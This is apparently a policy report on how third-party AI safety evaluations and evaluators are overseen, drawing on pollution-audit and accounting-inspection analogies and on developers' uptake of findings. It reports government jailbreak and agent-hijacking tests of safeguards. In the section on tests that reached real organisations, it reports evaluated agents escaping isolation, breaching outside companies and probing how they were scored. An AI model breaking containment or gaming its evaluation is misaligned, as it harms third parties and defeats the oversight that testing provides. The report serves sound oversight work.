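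Some criteria are much harder to meet without doing the underlying work. If a company states before testing what result would make it treat a model as dangerous, readers can use its own results to show that its conclusion is wrong. If it publishes its full elicitation method, a rival or a government institute can try to get a higher score. This difficulty probably helps explain why conditions for changing the conclusion and full elicitation details were among the seven criteria that no company met in 2025. Graders could give these items more weight and, after a report comes out, ask for the transcripts of a few randomly chosen tests.

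## How evaluators themselves are checked

Outside evaluators usually judge companies' models on terms the companies set. NPR reports that they work without uniform rules, have little bargaining power and face possible conflicts of interest. Whether an evaluator can do sound work and report it freely depends largely on its access, time, expertise and source of income. It also depends on who controls publication and whether anyone else reviews the work.

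Access determines which questions an evaluator can answer. Someone who can only send prompts to a finished model can measure how it responds, but can't check whether the developer monitors the copies its own staff use. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing the final version just before release is too late for some of the worst risks, because a model could do damage inside the company long before then. Apollo also argues that evaluators need to look inside models ("white-box" access), because models may recognise tests. Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, but both arguments seem sound.

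Short deadlines lead evaluators to narrow their work, as SecureBio did with Astra. Evaluators also need expertise in both the danger they are testing for and the model. A virologist who is new to language models may fail to elicit what a model can do, and a skilled prompter may not notice that the model's laboratory plan would not work.

METR refuses payment, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still depends on developers for access. Developers also have some control over publication, as OpenAI does with pre-release findings. Hardly anyone reviews the evaluators' work afterwards.

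Contracts set most of these conditions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They add that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Readers therefore can't tell whether a report is reassuring because the model was safe or because the contract limited what evaluators could test or publish.

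### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that such terms affect honesty comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required the most polluting plants to have a yearly audit by an outside firm, which measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. The plants choose and pay their auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, well below the estimated cost of taking all the measurements, so some auditors probably skipped measurements.

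Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly put 233 of 473 plants into a reformed group and left the other 240 under the usual rules for two years. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough for proper measurements and a small profit.
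- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

To score accuracy, the researchers compared each auditor's readings with the repeat readings:

Δ = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of repeat readings

Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary, puts different pollutants on one scale. The researchers averaged Δ separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings matched the repeats exactly would score 0. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

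The researchers also arranged repeat readings at some plants under the usual rules, without telling the auditors beforehand. For one air pollutant, the auditors had reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit, but 59% were over it in the repeat readings. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| Measure, all pollutants | Usual system | Effect of the reform |
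|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | Down 23 percentage points, or about 80% |
| Average under-reporting | 0.30 standard deviations | Down 0.21, or about 70% |
| Actual pollution, about six months after the last audits | 0.08 standard deviations above the reference average | Down 0.21 |
| Readings truly within the limit | 57% | Up 2.7 points, not statistically significant |

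The fall in false reports is large and well supported, but the fall in pollution is less certain because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of breaking the rules.

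Pollution fell without a clear rise in compliance because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and many of them stayed over the limit. These plants also faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against plants that exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of its actions against plants less than 50% over it. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that expected the regulator to punish them.

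The experiment can't show which part of the reform worked, because every plant in the reformed group got every part. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues thought some would fail on their own. Auditors could accept higher pay without reporting more accurately if nobody checked their readings, and plants could still choose a lenient auditor unless auditors were assigned at random.

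Paying auditors for accuracy may have helped, since reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as that pay began. The pay change was not randomised, so something else could have caused the jump. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more willing to report violations in the reformed group, so the reform did not work only by attracting more honest firms.

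### What could transfer to AI

A central pool is probably the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a levy into a fund that hired evaluators at fixed rates, so that no developer set its own evaluator's pay. But evaluators would still rely on developers for access, so the fund would need a rule barring developers from refusing the evaluators assigned to them.

Random assignment requires several evaluators to choose from, but the field has only a few dozen organisations, and far fewer can test whether a model helps with bioweapons. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where getting to know a client is costly.

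Repeat measurement is in one respect easier for AI than for pollution. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the evaluator tested. A second team could then rerun a random fifth of all evaluations. Suppose a false report gains an evaluator an amount *b*, a rerun exposes it with probability *q*, and exposure costs the evaluator *L*. The false report doesn't pay if

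qL > b

If *q* is 20%, the loss must be more than five times the gain. AI evaluators are not licensed, so they can't lose a certification as Gujarat's auditors could.

Paying evaluators for accuracy is the hardest part to transfer, because it needs a true value to compare with the report. A rerun shows whether a result is repeatable, but two teams that both elicit a model's capabilities poorly can reach the same wrong answer. A better test would be to plant a known flaw in a model and see which evaluators find it. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. However, a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

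The Gujarat experiment doesn't show that any one of the four parts would work on its own in an AI programme. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeated the readings might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The experiment is stronger evidence that auditors who report falsely under one set of terms can report much more honestly under another.

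### How the US inspects its auditors

American companies also hire their own auditors, but a regulator inspects the auditors' finished work. Congress created this regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Every year it inspects the firms that audit 100 or more listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years.

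Inspectors choose some of a firm's completed audits and examine parts of each, most often the revenue figures. The most serious kind of deficiency, a Part I.A finding, means that the auditor signed the report without enough suitable evidence for its opinion. The company's accounts may still have been correct. AI programmes need a similar definition of evaluation quality, based on whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

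Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such a finding:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% | 256 |
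| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

Audit deficiency rates are higher elsewhere in the profession. The PCAOB put the rate for all inspected firms at 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025.

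None of these figures is the share of all audits that are deficient. In its latest report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) says it chooses most of the audits it inspects because it thinks the accounts are more likely to contain serious errors, and the rest at random. Suppose a firm does 200 risky audits, of which 20% are deficient, and 800 ordinary ones, of which 5% are deficient. Overall, 80 of its 1,000 audits, or 8%, are deficient. If inspectors examine 54 risky audits and 10 ordinary ones, they should expect to find about 18% deficient. If they examine 32 of each the next year, the expected rate drops to 12.5%, even though the firm's work is no better.

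Selecting audits by risk is a sensible way to find bad ones, but a regulator that also wants to estimate the overall rate of bad audits should publish the results of its random sample separately. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) warns against treating the results as a comprehensive assessment of a firm. The Center represents the audit profession and has an obvious interest in saying this, but it is right about the statistics. The small samples also add uncertainty. Even if the 64 audits at each firm had been chosen at random, the 95% interval for the 8-point gap between Deloitte and KPMG would run from about −2 to 17 points.

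### When the inspector may be under pressure

The Big Four's sudden improvement has raised doubts about the PCAOB itself. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculates that the rate would have been 14% or 17% in 2025, not 8%, if the trend of earlier years had continued. A fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance. EY attributes its own result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

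The post suggests that the inspections may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required staff reductions. Firms also see a draft report and have 30 days to challenge its findings before the board, after which they can ask the SEC for a further review. The Big Four's reports for 2024 all carried the same date, but those for 2025 were spread over nine weeks, which would fit with some firms challenging findings. The process is confidential, and the post acknowledges that its explanation is speculative.

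International figures slightly support the doubts. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports on a survey by IFIAR, an international group of audit regulators. Its members found problems in 35% of the audits they inspected in 2025, up from 34% in the previous survey. The survey covers many countries and uses a different measure, so American auditors could still have improved.

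When the PCAOB criticises a firm's quality-control system, for example for poor training or supervision, the law stops it from publishing the criticism unless the firm fails to satisfy the board within 12 months. In September 2026, the PCAOB (2026) released withheld sections of two earlier reports for this reason. The rule gives firms an incentive to fix problems before the deadline, but outsiders never learn what was wrong at the firms that complied, or how well the board checked their fixes.

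An AI safety evaluation programme could adopt the basic method at modest cost. An outside panel would take a random sample of completed evaluations, read the transcripts and check whether the evidence supported each conclusion. Publishing the results would give AISI and CAISI a public measure of evaluation quality, which they lack. METR has few enough reports that a panel could check all of them.

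### Four levels of assurance

The PCAOB checks audit firms against settled auditing standards, which AI doesn't have. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's access and methods justify. They want auditors to look at the whole company, including its models, security, internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

| Level | What auditors rely on and examine | What they can rule out | Feasibility in January 2026 |
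|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly information from the company, usually about one system | Some problems with that system, provided the company's information is accurate | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at its risks | More problems, including some in how the company works | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Many more problems, but not significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |
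| AAL-4 | The same range, with methods strong enough to expose a company that is hiding something | Significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. The levels would make the limits of a reassuring result much clearer, because a reader who saw "AAL-1" on a report would know that its conclusion depended on the company having told the truth.

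An assurance level doesn't show how good the tests were. An auditor with the access required for AAL-2 could still use broken tasks or grade the answers badly, so a report would need both an assurance level and the minimum criteria for its evaluations. Brundage and colleagues ask for rigorous methods as a separate principle, and they want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for example after a major change to the model.

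They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers, to protect auditors' independence. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions.

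### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The government would have final approval of its standards, and the body could enforce them by withdrawing accreditation from auditors who do poor work. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how many audits take place and how good they are.

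This would fill a gap, but the doubts about the PCAOB show that a body dependent on the government for its board and budget may become lenient with powerful firms when the government changes. It would be safer if it had protected funding and published every finding its leaders removed from a draft, with their reasons.

A more basic objection is that nobody can enforce standards for a science that barely works. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people haven't figured out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. This is a good reason not to let an overseer impose one detailed method, but an overseer could still catch the many failures that are already easy to recognise, such as broken tasks or conclusions that the scores don't support.

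The authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, which would probably get more work if audits became routine. The paper states that not every author endorses every claim.

### What AI evaluators have now

Current standards are voluntary, including AEF-1, which comes from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum. If a developer offers too little time, an evaluator can cite AEF-1 and say publicly that its conditions weren't met. The Frontier Model Forum, which several large developers founded, also publishes guidance on third-party assessments. This guidance can make developers' practices more consistent, but developers are badly placed to decide how much independence their own assessors need. Neither group has the PCAOB's legal power to inspect an evaluator's files.

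Leading developers have recently promised to host "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the company with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that these evaluators start by assessing how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended. It also recommends that they publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

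More access doesn't guarantee better evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) says. An embedded evaluator could spend a month reading internal documents and attending meetings without learning whether the company's monitoring works. That would require a test, perhaps having an agent do something forbidden in a safe setting and seeing whether anyone noticed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around a specific safety claim by the developer, which the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. This seems a good way to turn access into evidence, provided the developer can't limit the assessment to claims it expects the evaluator to verify.

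Embedding could also make evaluators less independent, because they would work alongside the people they were judging and a developer could end the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

### Tests that reached real organisations

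Evaluators also have to run tests without harming anyone, and in 2026 developers did not always manage this. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

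METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. The evaluation had therefore failed both because it harmed an outsider and because its subjects were trying to learn how the scoring worked rather than just do the task.

Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models got into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this, but the delay suggests that such failures can go unnoticed or unreported for months.

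OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. NPR reports that both companies have since expanded their work with third-party evaluators. Apollo, which argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, has taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator.

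Stopping the tests prevented further accidents of the same kind, but the companies also learned less about what their models could do. A single test involves a similar trade-off. A model with no internet access can't attack a real organisation online, but it may also perform worse than it would with ordinary tools.

Before a dangerous test, an evaluator should at least check that the isolation works, agree in writing which systems the model may access, and have someone watching who can stop the test. Reviewers could check the records of a completed evaluation for each of these steps. The evaluator could also publish the total number of runs and the number in which a model went outside the agreed limits. The second number might rise only because monitoring had improved, so it would be a mistake to punish evaluators for every case they report.

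## Whether developers and governments act on findings

A developer that receives an adverse finding might send a polite reply or rebuild a safeguard, and a programme that records both as "responded" learns little from its own figures. Uptake is easier to judge in five grades:

1. Acknowledgement: the developer confirms that it has received the finding, and perhaps that it agrees.
2. Stated plan: it announces what it will do.
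3. Change: it alters a model, a safeguard, a release decision or a rule.
4. Attributed change: it also states publicly which finding led to the change.
5. Verified fix: somebody else retests and finds that the change works.

The grades suit governments too, which can cite a finding in a report, promise guidance, or pass a binding rule because of it.

A developer that quietly fixes a flaw protects its users just as well as one that publicly credits the evaluator, but outsiders can't count the quiet fix as a response to an evaluation. An evaluator can also verify a fix without knowing what prompted it, so a good record would list the cause of a change separately from whether the change worked. It would also include refusals. Evaluators are sometimes wrong, and some remedies are out of proportion to the risk, so a developer that declines a recommendation and explains why has done better than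 one that stays silent.

### The Belfer Center's count

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) provides the broadest public evidence on the uptake of evaluation findings. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, then looked for public signs that companies or governments had acted on them.

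| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reports, March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 | – |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 | About 2.5 per report |
| Adverse findings that the researchers could track | 211 | 18.8% |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 84.8% |
| Findings with a specific, proportionate and documented company response | 25 | 14.0% |

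The other 154 of the 179 significant findings (86.0%) had no such response.

Each of the 211 findings had to concern an identifiable model or developer and describe a possible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. This standard seems fair because companies can hardly object to their own definitions of danger, but the count could leave out hazards that the frameworks don't mention.

A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. This definition corresponds to an attributed change and doesn't require a retest, so the 14% is not a verified-fix rate, and some of the 25 responses may not have worked.

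The Belfer Center study also found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%). Only one case involved binding action, partly because few binding rules for frontier models existed during most of the period. The 19% has a different denominator from the 14% for companies, so the two figures don't show that governments were more responsive. A government can also cite a finding in a policy document with almost no effort, whereas a developer may have to retrain a safeguard.

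The study's abstract doesn't explain how the researchers judged whether a response was proportionate, or report how often coders agreed. Both could affect the result, because a strict coder might reject a partial fix that a lenient one would accept. But even if the coders had missed or wrongly rejected a response in one in ten of the 154 cases, the documented rate would rise only from 14% to about 23%.

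### What a missing response can mean

When the public record contains no response to a finding, the developer may have ignored it, fixed the problem privately, announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, or never received the finding.

Let f be the share of the 154 undocumented cases in which the developer did in fact make a suitable change. The true response rate is then

(25 + 154f) / 179

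| Share of undocumented cases with a private response | True response rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14% |
| 25% | 35% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 75% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% |

Most of the significant findings received a response only if developers acted in at least about 42% of the undocumented cases, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

Developers probably fix some flaws privately. A developer may close a flaw as part of a larger update without listing every change, and a detailed announcement could embarrass the company or help attackers find similar flaws. However, developers like to publicise their cooperation with evaluators, and one that had fixed nearly everything would have good reason to say so. The true rate is therefore probably above 14%, but these arguments aren't enough to estimate how far above.

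Some findings in the sample may also have had little chance of a response. The reports run to August 2026 and the study came out in November, so developers had only about three months to act on the latest findings. An academic team might have tested a model that the company had already replaced, or published a paper without contacting the company. If a model was good at virology but its developer already restricted dangerous virology requests, a new safeguard might not have been necessary. The abstract doesn't explain how the researchers coded such cases.

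The study covers only published reports, not findings that an institute shares privately with a developer. Developers may be more responsive to private findings, because they have usually agreed to the testing and can talk to the testers.

The study counts only documented responses, so companies may have acted on some of the other 86% of findings without documenting it publicly. The abstract accordingly concludes only that public evidence of consistent responses is limited. The 14% with documented responses still matters because outsiders deciding whether to trust a developer can judge only by what is public.

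### Flaws fixed after government testing

The public record contains some quick and substantial fixes. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and carries out tasks for people. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into.

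OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and attributed the change to CAISI's findings, but it doesn't mention a retest by CAISI. The case also shows how much a developer's response depends on the quality of the evaluation. If CAISI had stopped testing when the flaws looked harmless, it would have had a much weaker finding to report, and OpenAI would have had less reason to hurry.

From May 2025, AISI tried to find universal jailbreaks for OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, models without some of their safeguards, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for danger. The two teams met about once a week until the products came out in July and August. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing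 how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining the classifiers that detect dangerous content.

OpenAI describes a cycle in which AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again, so someone other than the developer retested the whole system. According to OpenAI, AISI believed the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

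This is good evidence of improvement, but readers can't calculate a verified-fix rate from it because OpenAI doesn't give the exact number of reports, how many led to a fix or how many fixes passed a retest. Some of the flaws may not have needed fixing. AISI had information that attackers lack, and OpenAI had switched off account bans for the tests, so a weakness that AISI found might have been very hard for anyone else to exploit.

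Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI access to several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes five kinds of problem that the testers found, which Anthropic acted on to different degrees. It patched one group of flaws. After the testers found a sophisticated universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness rather than a single attack. But for a jailbreak that the testers had recently produced with an automated system, Anthropic wrote only that it was using the result to improve its safeguards, which is closer to a plan than a completed change.

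The restructuring is the most encouraging of these responses. Anthropic kept giving the institutes access to newer versions, so they could check its work. The company doesn't say whether they retested each fix, and it gives no totals.

The institutes' statements add little to the companies' accounts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the same posts. The statements support the claim that the testing led to changes, but the public account of what changed and how well it worked comes from the companies that made the changes.

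OpenAI's control over what assessors publish about unreleased models can also make the public record look better than reality. One contract excerpt in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets a confidentiality period of two years, or longer for trade secrets. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But an assessor who retested an unreleased model and found that a fix had failed wouldn't be free to publish the result, so successful fixes are probably easier to read about than failed ones.

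### When the evaluator couldn't check the final version

AISI needed six hours of expert red-teaming to find a universal jailbreak that bypassed the hacking safeguards of GPT-5.5, which was released in April 2026. OpenAI said that it had addressed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI wasn't able to run the tests it needed to verify the final configuration.

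OpenAI also said that external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak. If outsiders ran those tests, someone other than OpenAI may well have checked the fix. But OpenAI arranged the campaigns and reported their results, and the team that found the flaw could not confirm that it was gone.

Transformer argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. It accepted that the safeguards might be sound and that monitoring users and banning suspicious accounts provided further protection, but it objected to OpenAI or any other frontier developer making the final decision alone.

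Retesting the updated safeguard looks like a small step compared with the work already done. AISI had the expertise, a working attack and a relationship with the company, and repeating the attack would presumably have taken much less time than finding it. A thorough retest would take longer, because testers would also have to look for new ways around the updated safeguard. A programme could plan for this by agreeing with the developer, before testing begins, that it will get the final version and a fixed number of days to test it.

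### What AISI's safeguard trend can show

UK AISI found a 40-fold difference between two models in the effort needed to jailbreak them. The comparison measures how hard an attack is, so it doesn't rely on a company's description of a fix. UK AISI notes that the strength of safeguards varies between models, so the result doesn't describe the whole industry.

The developers' own work may explain much of the 40-fold difference. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards, across three campaigns, and Anthropic runs public programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. The published comparison would fit equally well if a developer's own work had made its safeguards 20 times harder to defeat and AISI's findings had then doubled the difficulty, or if the developer's work had only doubled it and AISI's findings had raised it 20-fold.

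AISI's retests may also overstate how much a safeguard has improved if the developer trained it on AISI's own attacks. OpenAI used universal jailbreaks that AISI had found to measure and improve its monitoring. AISI would find the improved version harder to defeat because some of its known methods had stopped working, but a team with different methods might find a smaller improvement.

To separate these effects, an institute could run the same attack on the same model just before and just after a fix, so that nothing else changed, and then have a second team try new attacks. It could also ask developers whether they already knew about each flaw it reports. Developers might not always answer honestly, but even rough answers would give some idea of how many fixes would have happened without the institute.

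### An audit that led to measured improvement

A study of facial-analysis software came closer to linking an audit to a measured change. *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It publicly named IBM, Microsoft and Face++, whose systems made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

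Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They used the same photographs and added two companies.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
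| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three audited companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. This case includes a specific adverse finding, a change, and a retest by someone other than the company. The companies did not all do equally well in the retest, where IBM's system still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos, which had not been audited, suggests that the audit caused some of the improvement. Their error rates in August 2018 were about as high as the audited companies' initial rates. But Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so they couldn't tell whether those systems were also improving. The sample had only five companies, and the audited ones were not chosen at random. The audited companies also knew what kind of test they had failed and may have tuned their systems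 to pass it.

An AI institute would find parts of this hard to copy. *Gender Shades* gave each company a simple error rate on a fixed set of photographs, and publishing it didn't help anyone do harm. A frontier model's safeguards have no fixed list of weaknesses, and a published attack could be dangerous until the developer blocks it. But an institute could name the developer, publish a summary score, and repeat the test after a set time. The facial-analysis case suggests that such publicity can work even when auditors have no legal power over the companies.

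### The recommendations on gpt-oss

The most detailed public account of what advice a frontier developer accepted and declined concerns gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. A developer can't recall such a model or add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded, so advice is useful only if it comes before the release.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) further trained an open-weight model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. It still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review a draft of the study and recommend improvements to the method rather than repeat the experiments, which would have needed computing resources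 that few outsiders have.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11. It adopted 9 of the 12 that reviewers labelled high urgency (75%) but only 2 of the other 10 (20%), so it seems to have prioritised the most urgent ones. OpenAI says it also gave reasons for the recommendations it didn't adopt.

A 50% adoption rate is less impressive given the limits OpenAI set on the review, which meant that a willing developer could have carried out the 22 recommendations fairly easily. Recommendations were supposed to be feasible within 14 business days, using data the company could obtain. They also had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, and be relevant to catastrophic risk. A proposal for a six-month laboratory study, or advice not to release the model at all, would have been out of scope.

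METR (2025) then checked what OpenAI had done with its 17 recommendations:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented | High-urgency ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| More tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Mitigation | 1 | 0 | None made |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 5 of 6 |

OpenAI counted nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. The difference is probably due to a high-urgency request for clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches the "High" level, which METR classed as only partly addressed. OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. A developer could reasonably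 call this a response, but it didn't give outsiders enough information to check OpenAI's conclusion.

METR counted one recommendation as implemented even though OpenAI had only partly followed it. METR had asked for graphs showing how performance rose with more computing effort in the biology and hacking tests, and OpenAI provided them for only one test.

The totals are also inconsistent. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, leaving five from other reviewers. OpenAI counted 12 as high urgency, but METR gave that label to only six of its own, so the other six would have to come from those five. The two organisations must have counted or labelled some items differently, which needn't mean anyone did anything wrong. But if a company and its reviewer can't produce matching totals for 22 recommendations, an institute with hundreds of findings will certainly need to give each one a number and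 a fixed severity label.

Some of OpenAI's changes were substantial. METR had asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, a test about errors in laboratory protocols, because it was the only one of four biological tests on which o3 had not beaten experts. OpenAI's earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so the company corrected it and reran every model. It also trained the model on examples more like those in the test, so the evaluation simulated a stronger attacker.

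METR verified OpenAI's changes by reading the finished paper, not by running the experiments. Reading the paper can confirm that OpenAI added a dataset or a graph, but not that the new training brought out everything the model could do. METR was also under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison with an earlier draft from its discussion of the missing criteria, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR says the approval process didn't change its conclusions.

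The account is still far more useful than a statement that OpenAI welcomed outside feedback, because it shows how many recommendations there were, which ones OpenAI declined, and where the reviewer disagreed about the result. OpenAI adopted 11 recommendations, but this doesn't show that the model was safer, since they improved the study of its risks and not the model. These changes could have reduced the danger only if better evidence might have led OpenAI to delay or cancel the release.

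### METR's reviews of risk reports

METR has also reviewed documents in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk. In October 2025 it examined a report in which Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the full and public versions of the report, questioned staff, and commented on several drafts.

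METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 minor and 6 significant ones in an earlier version. These totals don't show how many of the original issues Anthropic resolved, because some of the final issues were new, according to METR. If three were new, for example, then 14 of the original 23 had gone, not 11. Anthropic also dealt with some concerns that METR had raised in conversation and never put on either list. Calculating a resolution rate would require following each issue from one draft to the next.

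METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the information it was removing from the public version of its report about how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between models. Anthropic then added more detail on this to the final report. METR had access to both the full and public versions, so it could confirm that the public one accurately described what Anthropic had left out.

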